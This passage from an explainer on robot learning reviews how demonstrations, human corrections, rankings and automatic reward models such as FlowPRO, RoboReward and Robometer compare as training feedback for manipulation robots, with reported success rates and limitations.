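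*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which works this way. In the paper's main experiments, partly trained programs supplied the demonstrations, and the true score determined the ranking. The learner did better than the best demonstration on most of the Atari games tested.

D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no ranking from the teacher. It clones the demonstrations and then runs the cloned policy with different amounts of random noise in its actions. It ranks noisier rollouts lower, assuming they are worse. For the cup, a run with random jerks would rank below a run without them. This assumption is reasonable if the cloned policy is much better than random behaviour, but the ranking adds no information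 about what the teacher wants.

T-REX and D-REX use rankings of demonstrations or noisy copies of them, whereas in episodic feedback a teacher ranks what the learner does during training. The difference matters if the fitted utility is wrong. For example, if the demonstration that spilled the least was also the slowest, the fitted utility may reward slowness, and the learner may end up barely moving the cup. A teacher could correct this by ranking the learner's new runs, but neither T-REX nor D-REX includes that step.

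### Turning a takeover into a preference

A correction contains an implicit comparison, because the teacher prefers the new behaviour to what the robot was doing. In DAgger, the learner simply imitates the expert's actions and learns nothing directly from its own mistake. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, used both. An operator with a virtual-reality headset supervised a real two-armed robot:

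1. The robot attempts the task. When it is about to fail, the operator stops it and rewinds it to a position just before the mistake. The program saves the stretch in between as the rejected rollout.
2. The headset displays an image of the scene at that earlier moment, so that the operator can put the objects back.
3. The operator steers the arms through the right continuation. The program saves this as the preferred rollout.

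Both rollouts start in the same state but soon diverge, so the program can't compare their later actions directly. For each state on the failed path, it constructs a smooth movement from there to the operator's path and treats that movement as better than what the robot did next.

Training combines imitation of the good actions with a loss similar to DPO. An extra penalty keeps the probabilities of the good and bad actions close to their values under the previous policy. The table gives success rates in per cent after three rounds of corrections, starting from the π0.5 model. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 100 test attempts each:

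| Training method | Packing cosmetics | Capping a pen | Inserting a USB plug | Packing a pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| DAgger with extra weight on new corrections | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| Marking actions as good or bad, as in RECAP | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| Comparing whole rollouts, as in GRAPE | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| FlowPRO | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 |

Part of FlowPRO's lead over DAgger comes from giving new corrections more weight, which any method could do. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and FlowPRO still leads there by six or seven points. With the older π0 model, it led the same method by four to nine points.

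The rejected actions helped most in unfamiliar situations. After one round of training on the cosmetics task, the full method succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 90% for imitating the good actions alone. When the objects started in places that the original demonstrations didn't cover, the full method succeeded 91% of the time and imitation alone 75%. Plain DPO, without the penalty or the imitation, succeeded only 13% of the time even with familiar starting positions. Its loss kept improving while the policy moved away from the good actions as well as the bad ones.

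Wu and colleagues started with 298 to 773 demonstrations per task and added 90 to 161 correction pairs over the three rounds. These numbers are modest, but each correction required an operator who could watch for mistakes, restore the scene and perform precise movements by remote control. All the methods in the table learned from corrections, so the experiment shows how to get more out of corrections but not whether ranking finished episodes would have been a better use of the operator's time.

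### What a correction implies

A correction can improve a robot's behaviour without making it ideal. If a teacher pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the new path is better than the old one, but it may still be a clumsy detour. A learner that imitates the new path will learn the detour too.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats corrections only as preferences. The study used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks. The program compared each correction with the movement the robot had planned but not yet carried out.

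These comparisons were much more useful when made point by point. In one test, the program had to infer the intended goal location from a correction. In the trials that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose the model settings, a single comparison of the two whole paths gave an average error of 0.70, while comparing the paths at 30 matching points reduced it to 0.07. The error is the KL divergence between the program's probabilities for possible locations and a narrow distribution around the true one. A whole-path comparison can hide where the paths differ, which is the same credit assignment problem that rankings of episodes have.

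The timing of a correction is also informative. If people step in once the robot's behaviour has become unacceptable, that behaviour was probably getting slightly worse from moment to moment shortly before they took over. Preferences built on this assumption worked best for predicting how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in the trials used to choose settings, and also worked well for inferring the goal. Combining them with the comparisons of corrected and planned movements gave good results on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

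The assumption won't fit every intervention, because a person may react late or tolerate a mistake for a while to see whether the robot recovers. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested the assumption that the robot's behaviour first improves and then deteriorates, but it did worse on both tests than the simpler one. The study didn't train a policy on any of these preferences, so it shows that corrections contain information about people's goals, but not how much a robot would improve by using that information.

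### Letting a program judge

Automatic judges save human time only if their scores are good enough to train on. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score progress on a task from 1 to 5, using video of the finished rollout. Because most recorded robot data shows successes, they created examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot.

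On a test set of 2,831 videos, the larger of their two models was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of 22 models. Annotators had checked every label, but they saw the proposed score and an AI model's reasons for it, and the researchers discarded any examples the annotators rejected. Agreement with people who scored the videos from scratch might be lower. On the 1,000 test episodes whose scores came from human evaluators of robot policies, the average error was 0.77.

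The researchers also compared automatic scores with human feedback on a real robot arm. Each training episode received one judgment at the end, either a success label from a person or a progress score from a model. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Source of the judgments | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
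| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10 | 45 |

Each figure comes from only 20 test attempts, so the gap between the person and RoboReward is uncertain. Training took 6,000 steps with at most 70 per episode, so a person had to label at least 86 episodes per task. This would be little extra work for someone already there to reset the scene.

Automatic scores can be wrong about whether a robot succeeded. The Google model gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper slid off the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and its description of the video included a firm grip and a successful pull. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 when the drawer did open. Lee and colleagues say that similar scoring errors affected RoboReward too.

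In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos of robots and people. The model learned to estimate progress in each frame and to tell which of two videos showed the task done better. A program made the comparisons without human rankings, placing successes above failures, videos of the right task above videos of a different one, and normal videos above versions that ran partly backwards.

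The researchers tested the model on new videos that included failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The correlation between its ranking and the correct order was 0.64, where 1 is perfect (the paper's text gives 0.66). If there were no ties, about 82% of pairs would be in the right order. A version trained only to estimate progress reached 0.31, and adding comparisons made only from successful videos raised this to 0.54. Comparisons are therefore also useful for training automatic judges, particularly when they include failures.

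In a test on a real robot where people only had to reset the scene, training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Training with RoboReward's scores reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

Robometer can't detect contact forces or grip strength, so it may not recognise a weak grip until the object slips. Liang and colleagues also warn that it may miss rare failures and that they didn't train it to recognise dangerous states. In training, it compared eight frames from each video. In a 20-second cup run, these could be almost three seconds apart, so a brief tilt might not appear in any of them.

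An automatic judge that needs fewer resources ranks the learner's rollouts by comparing them with a few demonstrations of the same task. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a rollout has advanced through the stages of a demonstration in the right order. It scores each stretch of a rollout by the progress between its start and its end, so a stretch that goes from 30% to 70% of the task ranks above one that goes from 80% to 90%. Adding up the level of progress reached at each step would have favoured the second stretch just for starting further along.

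If there are several demonstrations, the program scores the stretch against each one and keeps the highest score, because a different route isn't necessarily worse. It discards pairs with similar scores and trains the policy on the rest with a version of contrastive preference learning.

On five simulated manipulation tasks, this raised success rates from about 40% to an average of 75%. Ranking the same kind of data with Robometer gave an average of only 45%. Here, a few demonstrations of the actual task were a better guide than a large general model. Luu and colleagues also tested a pretrained robot model on ten household tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 rollouts per task. Success rose from 51% to 72%, while cloning the demonstrations and successful rollouts reached 65%.

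The method struggles when something blocks the camera's view, and when a task requires the robot to undo a step before it can continue. For instance, if the arm puts the cup down to get a better grip, the program may count this as a lack of progress. The researchers checked the rankings against the simulator's scores, not human judgments.

All three automatic judges measure task progress, and the human checks of RoboReward also concerned progress, but a teacher may care about other things too. Two cup runs can both reach the table without a spill, yet one may be so abrupt that it alarms people nearby. A progress score could be equal for both runs, or even higher for the abrupt one because it was faster.

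### Which feedback suits which task?

Rankings have the clearest advantage when several runs succeed but the teacher cares how they succeed. Freeform Preference Learning did much better on the toast task than cloning successful runs, and PrefPI changed how high and how fast a robot moved a cube it could already put on a plate. If the teacher only wants the task done and some attempts already succeed, success labels can be enough, as they largely were when RECAP trained a robot to fold T-shirts.

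Demonstrations have helped most at the start of training, when good behaviour is too rare for the learner to find by itself. Corrections have worked best on precise tasks where a skilled operator could see a failure coming. Automatic scores have worked when the goal was visible on camera and there were too many rollouts for people to review. Even then, a person can rank a sample of the rollouts to check whether the scores still make sense.

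None of these experiments compared demonstrations, corrections and rankings of whole episodes on the same task with equal human time for each. Ibarz and colleagues came closest by adding up hours of play and labelling, but their comparisons were of short clips and mostly came from a script. They also left out the time the expert had spent learning to play the games well. A fair comparison would have to include that practice and the time an operator spends watching attempts that need no correction.
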